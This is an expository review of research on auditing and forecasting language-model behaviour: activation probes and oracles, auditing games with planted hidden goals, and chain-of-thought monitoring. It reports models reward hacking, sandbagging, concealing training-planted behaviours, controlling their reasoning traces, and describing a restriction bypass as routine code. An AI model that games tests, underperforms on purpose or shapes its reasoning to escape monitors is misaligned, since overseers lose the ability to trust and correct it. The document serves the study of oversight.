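A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a probe warns in time. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, studied replies in which a model gets stuck repeating itself. Every such reply ran to the 4,096-token limit, so a rule that flags any reply reaching the limit had a nearly perfect AUROC, even though it could never warn before the repetition began.

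Each probe's threshold was set so that it raised an alarm on at most 5% of normal replies in a validation set. For Apertus 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the typical first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the model started repeating itself. For Mistral 7B, it came after the repetition started. Probes on different layers of Apertus all had an AUROC above 0.96, but the probe on the best layer flagged seven times as many of the last 256 tokens before the repetition as the probe on the worst. An auditor who chooses a probe by AUROC alone could therefore end up with one that detects repetition but rarely warns of it in advance.

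In Raghav's experiment, the probe was good at identifying the step that would leak the secret, only modestly accurate at predicting a leak in the current or next round, and weak at predicting whether the agent would ever leak it. An operator can use a last-moment warning to block a single message, but someone deciding whether to deploy the agent needs a longer forecast.

False alarms also build up over a long task. Raghav's probe caught 82% of the leaks at a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless steps. At that rate, an agent that takes 20 harmless steps has a 64% chance of triggering at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. Raghav found that stopping the agent at any alarm would have halted most harmless episodes. The probe also flagged cases where the agent had permission to share the information, so it was detecting upcoming disclosures more than rule violations.

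### What an outsider would need

An outsider needs open weights or the developer's help to get activations. With open weights, the outsider can run saved conversations through the model again, as Raghav did. But anyone who can do that can also let the model continue and observe what it does. A probe's main advantage is then speed, because it needs only one pass over the prompt.

If the weights are private, the developer could supply activations, or run an auditor's probe and report the scores. The auditor would also need labeled examples of the behavior. Ashok and May found that fewer than 1,000 examples were often enough, but these have to include cases where the behavior occurred. For a behavior that appears in 1 in 10,000 conversations, collecting 500 cases would take about 5 million conversations. Developers can create examples with difficult prompts, but the probe is then trained on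 unusual inputs and may do worse on ordinary ones.

A model produces activations only when it is given an input, so using a probe still requires a realistic sample of conversations and can't reveal a backdoor whose trigger nobody has typed. Even when the trigger appears, a probe trained without examples of it may not detect it.

Updates to the model can make a probe unreliable. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that quantization mostly left probes working, while fine-tuning often made them less accurate. Probes for private information lost the most accuracy, and those that distinguish refusal from compliance were fairly stable. Similarly, in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, probes for harmful requests ranked prompts about as well after further training as before, but a threshold set on one dataset did not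 work on another. Duan recommends retesting probes after any fine-tuning, which an outside auditor can do only if the provider announces the change.

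## Tools that put activations into words

A probe measures one thing that its builder chose in advance, such as whether a model is about to refuse. An auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for can instead use tools that describe a model's activations in ordinary language or answer open questions about them.

### Decoders that answer questions

A language model turns each input token into a list of numbers before processing it. Activations are also lists of numbers, so a second language model can learn to take them as input in place of words. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026) trained a copy of Llama 3 8B to do this. The copy, called the *decoder*, receives activations from the original Llama along with a question in English, and answers in English.

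To make training examples, the researchers put an instruction in front of an ordinary question, such as "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" The original model processes this text, and they save the activations from one of its middle layers. The decoder must answer a question like "How will the assistant speak?" with "Like a pirate". In some examples it gets only the activations for the question about the sky, which keeps it from learning to pick out the word "pirate" from the activations for the instruction. The decoder can still answer because attention carries information about the instruction into the later activations.

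Pan and colleagues tested whether the decoder could uncover a hidden system prompt telling Llama to pretend to be a famous person or character. The decoder got only the activations from the user's messages, while GPT-4 read the whole conversation, including Llama's replies. When the 25 possible people were all scientists, the decoder's answers identified the right one 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4 did. With an easier, more varied list, the lead was 2.7 points. In one conversation, Llama hinted that it was a codebreaker, which fits both Alan Turing and Claude Shannon. The decoder's answers pointed more clearly to Shannon, the correct choice.

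Here activations clarified what the transcript left ambiguous, at least for GPT-4, now an old model. The researchers also knew what kind of secret to look for, since they asked the decoder to name "the assistant's most famous discovery". A rule that rarely applies, like a limit on refunds, might be harder to recover than a persona, which affects almost every reply. An auditor who can get activations can often get the system prompt too, so a decoder may be most useful for checking that the disclosed prompt is the one in use.

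Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a wider range of tasks. Each decoder, called an *activation oracle*, learns from about a million examples. Some are Pan and colleagues' questions about system prompts, and others are yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle must guess the words just before or after the point where the activations came from. These examples need no labels, so any text can supply them.

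The oracle's input contains a placeholder for each activation. At an early layer, the researchers take the oracle's own activation at that placeholder, $h$, and add the activation they want to interpret, $v$, after scaling it to the same length as $h$:

$$h' = h + \|h\| \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

For example, if $h$ is (3, 4), its length is 5. If $v$ is (0, 20), scaling it to the same length gives (0, 5), and the sum is (3, 9). This scaling lets one oracle handle activations of very different sizes, including differences between two models' activations.

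One test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle was trained only on the original Gemma's activations, but it named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. In another test, a model followed a coded instruction that it had learned not to reveal. The oracle uncovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the earlier method, but unusual prompts that led the model to reveal the secret worked better than either.

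When a model isn't hiding anything, asking it can work far better than reading its activations. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people. The oracles for three open models named facts such as a person's favorite food about 14% of the time when given activations from a sentence containing only the person's name. The models themselves correctly answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people.

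Oracles also guess often, and their training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty. In its summary of the research, Anthropic warns that an oracle may reach conclusions that the original model never did. For example, a model might notice several details about a user without concluding that the user is Irish, and the oracle might draw that conclusion from the details. A forecaster who trusted the oracle would then expect the model to act on a belief it doesn't have.

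### Descriptions and features

Unlike an activation oracle, which needs a question, a *natural-language autoencoder* describes an activation without one. An autoencoder learns to convert data into another form from which it can rebuild the original, and here that form is text. Anthropic's post on *Would this change your answer?* quotes one such description, which described Gemma 3 27B as "likely generating a random integer between min and max" when the model was explaining code that generates random numbers.

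A *sparse autoencoder* breaks an activation into a few items from a long fixed list of *features*:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed list of numbers that represents one feature, and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. Almost all the $f_i$ are zero. The features have no names, so a language model usually writes a label for each one based on texts where it is strong. An activation might be 3.1 times a feature labeled "government regulation" plus 1.4 times one labeled "criticism". The result is a list of topics that doesn't specify how they are related.

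Decoders and oracles are usually copies of the model they interpret, so building one requires access to that model's weights. Claude Haiku 3.5's weights are private, but Karvonen and colleagues, who included researchers at Anthropic, were able to train an oracle for it.

### Auditing games

Much of the evidence for these tools comes from *auditing games*, in which researchers fine-tune a model to have a hidden behavior and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two games with human teams. In the 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden goal of exploiting flaws in its reward, using techniques that included sparse autoencoders. In the other game, run by Taylor and colleagues, access to outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

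Four teams are too few to separate a tool's value from its users' skill. The teams also can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so later studies use AI agents as investigators.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave such an agent information about how fine-tuning had changed a model's activations. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

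$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000} \sum_{n=1}^{10{,}000} \left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{j,n} - h^{\text{original}}_{j,n}\right)$$

They turned this average into words in two ways. One lists the tokens most closely associated with it, and the other, called *steering*, adds a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model writes. Training on sequences of numbers had given one Qwen model a preference for cats. When steered, it responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a line about "a cozy cat coffee".

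The agent, GPT-5, then had to describe what each of 33 models had been trained on. The table shows how often it identified at least the general subject and how often it gave a detailed description.

| What the agent had | General subject | Detailed description |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replies and 50 queries | 39% | 1% |
| Activation differences and no queries | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and 5 queries | 91% | 30% |

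The differences therefore helped the agents far more than additional queries did. But Minder and colleagues attribute much of this success to how researchers had trained the models. If every training example is about cake, a model can improve its predictions by representing cake all the time, and it continues to do so on unrelated text. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents' average scores no longer exceeded the level for naming the general subject. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no detectable trace.

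This method could help an auditor find out how a company adapted a public model for a narrow purpose. It requires the original model for comparison, as do the adapters that Goel and colleagues trained to describe weight changes. It is much less likely to reveal a tendency that emerged during a developer's ordinary training.

### What more access was worth

AuditBench compares levels of access on a larger and more varied set of models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests. Half the models learned their behavior from conversations that demonstrate it, and half from documents that describe it. The researchers also trained every model not to confess, using a weaker method for some and a stronger one for others. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times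 with each tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

Some of the tools need more control over the text than an ordinary chat interface gives. With them, the agent can write the start of the model's reply, have the model write the user's next message, or have it continue a text outside any conversation.

| Access | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
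| Ordinary chat, plus results from Petri's standard tests | 30.9% |
| Control over the text, agent writes the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Control over the text, second model writes the prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Activations, average of five tools | about 35.5% |

Control over the text helped only when a second model wrote the prompts, up to 100 at a time. When the agent wrote its own prompts, it never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The gain may therefore come partly from the number and variety of prompts. No comparable test had a second model write prompts for ordinary chat.

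The figure for activations combines results that differed between groups of models. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the activation tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations, with the same weaker training, the tools made almost no difference. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. One tool, which steered models toward honesty, accounted for much of the poor performance. It often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent succeeded only 22.3% of the time with it. The other four tools averaged roughly 39%, well below the best tools that needed only control over the text.

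Activation tools helped a lot in some cases. With one model that was skeptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat, 8 using a sparse autoencoder, and 14 using an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 using each of two of the tools in which a second model wrote the prompts.

In other cases the agent failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked generic questions about coding and missed the cheating. A more capable agent might have investigated those features further.

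### The same behavior, trained differently

The differences between groups in AuditBench suggest that the way researchers plant a behavior affects how easily others can find it. But the models also varied in how strongly they showed their behavior, which could explain some of the differences. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery* by adjusting the training so that models with the same behavior showed it about equally often. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless behaviors in small models: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in discussions of the military.

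The models still differed widely in how easily a tool could reveal the behavior. An investigator using activation oracles identified it 41.1% of the time on average. Szablewski and colleagues then trained new models from a different family, which learned the behavior only by imitating the first models' replies. The success rate on the new models was 16.3%. The researchers suggest that the first models were easier to read partly because their training data had an unnatural style. The new models learned from ordinary replies and didn't pick up that style.

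When the researchers used a more realistic method, adding the behavior to the data for one stage of a model's normal training, the oracles succeeded only 10.8% of the time. Repeated runs with the training data in a different order gave similar results, so the gaps between methods are unlikely to be due to chance.

Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide a behavior, contrary to what Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it clearly lowered accuracy twice, raised it twice, and made little difference four times. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the exact rates may not apply to larger ones. Still, these results are a good reason not to use a tool's success on one set of planted behaviors to estimate how often it will work in practice.

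### Forecasting the effect of an edit

*Would this change your answer?* tests the tools on behaviors that nobody planted. Its automated experiments, called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), provide forecasting questions with known answers. These are the same experiments that traced behaviors to single lines in system prompts.

CHIVE begins by running a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real users. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the replies, looks for unexpected behavior that occurs at least 30% of the time, and writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behavior. An agent then edits the prompt to find the cause. Another model uses the question to classify every reply before and after an edit, and a separate judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation. The forecasting test uses only the measured rates, not the explanation.

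In one example, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function picks a whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of error in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the two inputs a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Gemma apparently relied on the names instead of the arithmetic. Showing the function without the rest of the script hardly changed the error rate, which went from 87% to 93%.

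Each forecasting question proposes an edit and asks whether it will change the rate of the behavior by at least 30 percentage points. The answer is yes if the measured change was at least 50 points and no if it was at most 15. No question uses an edit whose effect fell in between. The answer is yes for renaming the inputs, which moved the rate by 83 points, and would be no for removing the rest of the script. The questions whose answer is no aren't trivial, because the investigating agent had considered each edit worth trying.

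The researchers also removed questions where the cause was vague, the result could not be reproduced, or the edit changed several things at once. This left 1,294 questions about Gemma 3 27B and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

A forecaster, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and the question and estimated the probability that the answer was yes. In other runs it could also call an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. It could read activations but could not change them or edit the prompt. Either change would have let it run something close to the experiment it was supposed to predict. The table shows AUROC for Gemma with three forecasters.

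| What the forecaster had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No forecaster predicted better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone, and two of the tools made Gemini's forecasts clearly worse. The tools also didn't help with questions about Qwen3-8B, whether or not it wrote a reasoning trace, or with the unfiltered set of Gemma questions. Changing the number of tool calls made no difference. The researchers had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success. All four researchers had worked on activation oracles, and three on natural-language autoencoders,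 so they had good reason to want the tools to work.

The tools affected the forecasters' answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus changed its answer, usually to "no effect", on 16% of the questions where the edit had an effect and 10% of those where it didn't. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the first group and rose from 74% to 81% on the second.

Two cases from earlier runs show how the same tool could help or mislead. In the first, Gemma had misread an expression in a user's code as a way to stop a compiler from optimizing it. Opus initially predicted that the error depended on the surrounding code. The autoencoder's descriptions repeated the idea about optimization but didn't mention that code, which suggested a memorized association. Opus then correctly raised its estimate of the chance that the error would occur without that code from 25% to 72%.

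In the other case, Gemma looked up the streamer "xqc" although the user had not named anyone. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. With only the transcript, Opus noticed that the name appeared nowhere else and estimated a 56% chance that changing the default would have an effect. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so when Opus also had those, it concluded that the default didn't matter and lowered its estimate to 32%.

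The descriptions almost never stated what caused a behavior. Opus searched the descriptions for 479 Gemma questions where the edit had an effect, looking for any that explicitly linked the edited part of the prompt to the behavior. It found one for 3 questions (0.6%). Extending the search to descriptions of every token in the transcript, including those the forecaster hadn't selected, raised this to only 1.2%.

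Weaker hints were more common, appearing for 47% of the questions where the edit mattered and 30% of those where it didn't. But adding them to the transcript-only forecast changed its AUROC by just 0.001, so they mostly repeated information already in the transcript.

### Why planted behaviors are easier to find

A planted behavior can leave content in a model's activations that didn't come from the prompt. If a model is secretly guiding a user toward the word "moon", an oracle may detect "moon" in a conversation where nobody has mentioned it. The word's presence is suspicious even if the auditor doesn't know how the model uses it.

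The causes that CHIVE finds are usually in the prompt. In the randomNum example, a tool that reports "min", "max" and "random integer" only repeats words from the user's code. The list doesn't show whether those words caused the mistake, which is what a forecaster needs to know.

The two kinds of study also involve different tasks. In an auditing game, the investigator tries to find out whether a model has a hidden behavior, without knowing at the start what it is. In CHIVE, the forecaster knows the behavior and predicts how it would respond to a changed input. The results are compatible because a tool could be good at the first task and useless for the second. The experiments by Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the success on planted behaviors is fragile, since training the same behavior in a different way can remove much of the signal.

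### What the tools are still good for

CHIVE describes its test as a proxy, because anyone who can query a model could make the edit and see what happens. Developers want these tools for questions that are harder to check. For example, in the reports it publishes with new models, Anthropic uses them to look for signs that a model knew it was being tested or was concealing something.

Behaviors of that kind may have clearer representations in the activations than a mistake about random numbers does. CHIVE also doesn't establish how well any tool could have done, since the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without trying them. The causal link might be in the activations but missed by current tools, or finding it might require the weights.

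The researchers still think the tools can provide evidence about a model's internal state that no other method offers. But claims about that state often imply a prediction about behavior. If a tool indicates that a model considered it legitimate to bypass a permission check, this is reassuring only if the model would have respected the check had it thought bypassing it was illegitimate. The researchers recommend treating such causal claims as "suggestive evidence" and testing them with experiments where possible. They also note that most case studies in Anthropic's reports don't compare the tool with a reader who has only the transcript.

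Some researchers value the tools mainly as a source of ideas to test. CHIVE checked this against four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had helped explain a strange behavior. It described each behavior to two older Claude models without revealing the cause, and they named the cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. In one case, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because someone had translated the prompts in its training data but not the replies. Claude Opus 4.1 included this cause among its first three guesses in all ten attempts.

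Someone has to notice the behavior before this kind of guessing can begin. CHIVE describes the tools as more promising for scanning large numbers of transcripts for unusual readings, or for suggesting what a fine-tuned model might be hiding.

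## Reasoning traces read as text

A model writes its reasoning trace in words before it acts. People can read the trace directly, whereas reading activations takes a probe or a second model that turns them into words. If the model works out what to do in the trace, someone who reads it in time can often predict the action.

### Why a trace should contain the reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues from the design of the transformer that a model can't avoid using its trace on hard enough tasks. A transformer's computation runs through a fixed number of layers, and results move only from earlier layers to later ones. To bring a result from the last layer back to the first, the model has to write a token, which then becomes part of its context. A long series of steps, each depending on the one before, must therefore pass through written text.

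Suppose a model has 100 layers and each layer can do at most one step of a calculation. A calculation with 1,000 steps that each depend on the one before then takes at least ten passes through the layers, with a token written between passes, or at least nine tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits back to the first layer, so a calculation with large intermediate results will take many more than nine.

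This shows that the model uses information in the text, but people may not be able to understand it. In principle, a model could give ordinary words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because they learned to write from human text. They also warn that a trace may show only the harmless part of the reasoning, even on a hard task.

The argument applies only when the task needs a long series of steps. On easier tasks, a model may still write out reasoning it doesn't need, which Korbak and colleagues call a *propensity* to think out loud, as opposed to a *necessity*. Training can change a propensity much more easily than a necessity. An agent needs only one or two commands to forward a confidential file, so nothing in the transformer's design forces it to write down why. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the success of reading traces has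 come from necessity and how much from propensity. For everyday decisions like this one, a forecaster probably depends almost entirely on propensity.

Traces can also contain intentions that a model has learned to keep out of what it tells users, because developers usually reward a reasoning model for its final answer and don't grade the trace. Researchers have found remarks such as "Let's hack" in the traces of models that went on to exploit a flaw in their tests. Traces become less revealing if a developer starts rewarding them for looking safe.

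### Comparing readers of traces and actions

Developers often have one AI model review another's actions and reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The reviewing model, or *monitor*, can be given the reasoning trace, the actions or both, so researchers can measure what the trace adds.

OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra with a set of tests that Guan and colleagues had published in December 2025 in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Astra performs a task, and the monitor answers a question about what Astra did. There are three kinds of test:

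- *Intervention* tests change something in the model's environment, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether the change influenced the answer.
- *Process* tests use tasks with few possible solutions, such as a math problem that only certain theorems can solve, and ask which steps the model took.
- *Outcome-property* tests ask about a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

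Outcome-property tests come closest to forecasting the next action, because a monitor given only the input and the trace has to infer a property of the unseen output. Intervention tests check whether the answer would have been the same without the hint.

OpenAI scores a monitor by combining its true positive rate, the share of real cases it catches, with its true negative rate, the share of other cases it correctly clears:

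$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

Monitors that read the trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions, both in the original study and in the tests of Astra. Their scores generally rose with the length of the trace. The advantage depends on the behavior. A command that deletes a database is alarming regardless of the reasoning behind it, but a wrong answer on a safety test could be a mistake or deliberate underperformance, and the actions alone may not show which.

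These comparisons don't measure how much a trace would improve a forecast, because the action-only monitor is given the action, which a forecaster wouldn't have. No monitor was given only the input, so it isn't clear how much of the trace reader's score came from information about the task. Simple text classifiers did surprisingly well in the experiments on activations, and they might do well here too.

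After a 2026 hacking incident involving its agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI said that a monitor reading the agents' traces would probably have caught the activity. The monitor wasn't running at the time, so this is the company's own estimate.

### Hints that the trace doesn't mention

To find out what traces omit, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint. If the model switches to the answer the hint suggests, the hint probably caused the switch. They then check whether the trace mentions the hint:

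$$\text{mention rate} = \frac{\text{switches where the trace mentions the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They biased GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 either by giving them example questions in which the correct option was always (A) or by suggesting an answer in the prompt. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models justified their wrong answers without mentioning the bias.

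Those models had not been trained to reason at length and explained themselves because the prompt asked them to. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models that had this training (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*). They gave the models six kinds of hint, including a remark that a Stanford professor favored a particular answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The researchers also trained a model in settings that rewarded it for following hints to wrong answers. The model learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most settings its traces mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases.

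None of this contradicts the necessity argument, because following a hint takes almost no reasoning. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind stated their findings on harder tasks in the title of a 2025 paper, *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also fits the argument, reporting no sign that Astra hides reasoning it needs inside unrelated text.

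Astra's traces sometimes omit an influence on its answer. In a test called Health Queries: Patient Opinion, a change to the input shifted Astra's answers, but its traces gave reasons that appeared unrelated to the change. Astra's final answers acknowledged the change more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. So the final answer can sometimes reveal an influence that is hard to detect in the trace.

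An omitted hint is only one way a trace can be unfaithful. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three, each with its own test:

| Problem | What happens | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalization | The model settles on an answer, then writes reasons for it | Add a hint and check whether the trace mentions it |
| Scaffolding | Writing the tokens helps the model compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Edit the trace and check whether performance falls as expected |
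| Hidden coding | The exact choice of words carries information that a reader can't see | Reword the trace and check whether performance falls |

The last two tests require changing a trace and having the model continue from it. An outsider can do this with published weights, but often can't through a company's public service.

### Which forecasts an omission spoils

A trace that omits a hint may be no less useful for predicting what the model will do next. If the trace concludes that the answer is C, the model will almost certainly answer C, whatever led it there. Rationalization can even make the answer easier to predict, because the model settles on it early, as DeepSeek-R1's activations suggested it did on simple exam questions.

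Omissions from the trace do the most harm to predictions of how a model would answer if its prompt were different. Suppose a model answers the same question 100 times with a hint pointing to C, and chooses C 60 times. In 20 of those runs, it would have chosen C without the hint. The hint changed its answer in the other 40 but appears in only 10 of those traces, so someone reading the other 30 could wrongly predict that the model would still choose C if the hint were removed.

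| Reason for answering C | Runs | Traces that mention the hint | Answer without the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hint | 40 | 10 | Something else |
| The model would have chosen C anyway | 20 | 0 | C |

Suppose a forecaster has to predict, for each of the 60 runs, whether removing the hint would change the answer. If they predict a change only where the trace mentions the hint, they will be right for 30 runs, or 50%. That is worse than predicting a change every time without reading the traces, which would be right for 40 runs, or 67%.

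Estimates for a whole deployment are also too low if they count only what traces mention. In the example, the traces mention the hint in 10 of the 40 cases where it mattered. An auditor who knew this 25% mention rate could multiply by four to correct the count, but the rate varies a lot between models and kinds of hint, from under 2% to 39% in the results of Chen, Benton and colleagues.

Searching for hidden behavior tolerates more omissions in the traces, because one revealing trace may be enough. If 1% of the traces in which a behavior occurs mention the real reason for it, someone who reads 300 of those traces has a 95% chance of finding at least one mention, assuming that each trace has an independent chance of containing one. The behavior must also have already occurred, so reading traces won't reveal a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

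### Shorter traces and more control

Several properties that make traces useful weakened during 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a test of whether models can change their traces when told to, for example by avoiding certain words or writing only in lowercase. The models then available mostly couldn't, which OpenAI found reassuring because a model that can't control its trace probably can't hide its reasoning there either.

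Six months later, the company reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and much better at controlling its trace. On traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. AISI's own test found a rise from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told Astra to think about anything else. Astra filled its trace with sunlight on a wooden desk and dust in the air, and still answered correctly. (This was a question of recall, which needs no written steps.)

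A model can control its trace without misusing that ability. AISI's result applies to models that had explicit instructions, and Astra's control still fell sharply in longer stretches of reasoning. But the ability makes a reassuring trace weaker evidence, especially in a conversation where someone else could have told the model what to write.

Most of the fall in Astra's monitorability occurred because its traces were shorter than Sol's and more of them were empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared traces of similar length, the gap narrowed, and for longer traces it largely closed in three of the tests. At medium reasoning effort, where Astra's traces were much shorter, it scored lower in almost every test. Reasoning effort therefore affects how much a forecaster can learn from a trace, as well as what the model does.

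Astra's wording was also sometimes less revealing. When it got around a restriction in a programming task, its shorter traces tended to describe the workaround as ordinary code organization, whereas Sol's more openly described bypassing the restriction. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment. AISI found that Astra's reasoning was generally understandable but more compressed than that of earlier models, with more phrases whose meaning was unclear.

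Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. In two tests this was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. In another, Astra scored better only because it hid leaked information less skillfully. Some of the other differences came from monitor errors or were based on very few cases. Monitors that saw both the trace and the actions still generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

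### Solving problems without written steps

The necessity argument holds only for problems that a model can't solve without writing out its reasoning, so researchers have tried to measure how hard a problem must be before that happens. AISI gives a model math competition problems and makes it answer with no written working. It expresses each problem's difficulty as the time a strong student would need to solve it. The model's *time horizon* is the difficulty at which it solves half the problems.

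In AISI's tests before Astra's release, the horizon was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. AISI warned that Astra's figure might be too high if similar problems had appeared in its training data. AISI's December report has similar results. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models solved problems of about 6 minutes at most. These times indicate how hard the problems are, not how long the model takes, as it answers at once.

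OpenAI observed the same change in its own tests, including on tasks that require an immediate number and leave no room for working in the answer. It doesn't plan to offer customers a version of Astra with reasoning switched off. But Astra leaves some traces nearly empty even with reasoning on, so its ability to solve problems without written working also matters in ordinary use.

Math problems are an imperfect guide to other decisions. An agent may be able to solve a 30-minute math problem without a written trace but still need a long one to plan a week's work on unfamiliar software. Deciding whether to forward a file takes far less reasoning than either, and even older models could presumably do it without a trace. The new results mainly matter for forecasting moderately complicated behavior, which used to require written steps but may not anymore.

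Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the institute's full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

### Why models need to write less

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study, trace the ability to reason without writing largely to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They measure how well it does so by its *perplexity*:

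$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and $N$ is the number of tokens. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Wang and colleagues found that lower perplexity improves reasoning without a trace, as do some changes to the model's design. They found that later stages of training can instead make a model better at controlling its trace, both through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, and through training on text written by other models.

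They describe both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect traces to become less useful as models improve. That seems likely, because lower perplexity is one of developers' main goals. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post that collects evidence from several sources, also reports a strong correlation between perplexity and the ability to work without a trace. It calls on all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models. This would let outsiders estimate how far to trust a new model's trace before anyone had tested it, although a correlation across models can't by itself separate perplexity from everything else that changes between generations.

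Better pretraining could help even though it doesn't add layers. The necessity argument limits only the number of steps a model can take before it writes, and a better model may do more in each step.

Design changes can raise the limit. A *looped transformer* sends its results through the same layers several times before it writes a token. If the 100-layer model in the earlier example went through its layers four times per token, it could finish the 1,000-step calculation in three passes instead of ten, with as few as two written tokens in between. Press reports said that Astra has a looped design, but Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. OpenAI says it is quite confident that design changes didn't cause Astra's greater control over its trace, but they could still have helped it reason without one.

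Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed measuring *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. Greenblatt and colleagues want developers to report this number and have outsiders verify it. An auditor could use it to estimate how much hidden reasoning a model is capable of, but not how much it actually does.

The trend may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards traces for being informative about the model's output. The reward is based on mutual information, which measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the output for a reader with unlimited computing power. If a model refuses half of all requests and its traces always make clear which ones, the traces carry one bit of information about refusal, whereas identical traces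 would carry none.

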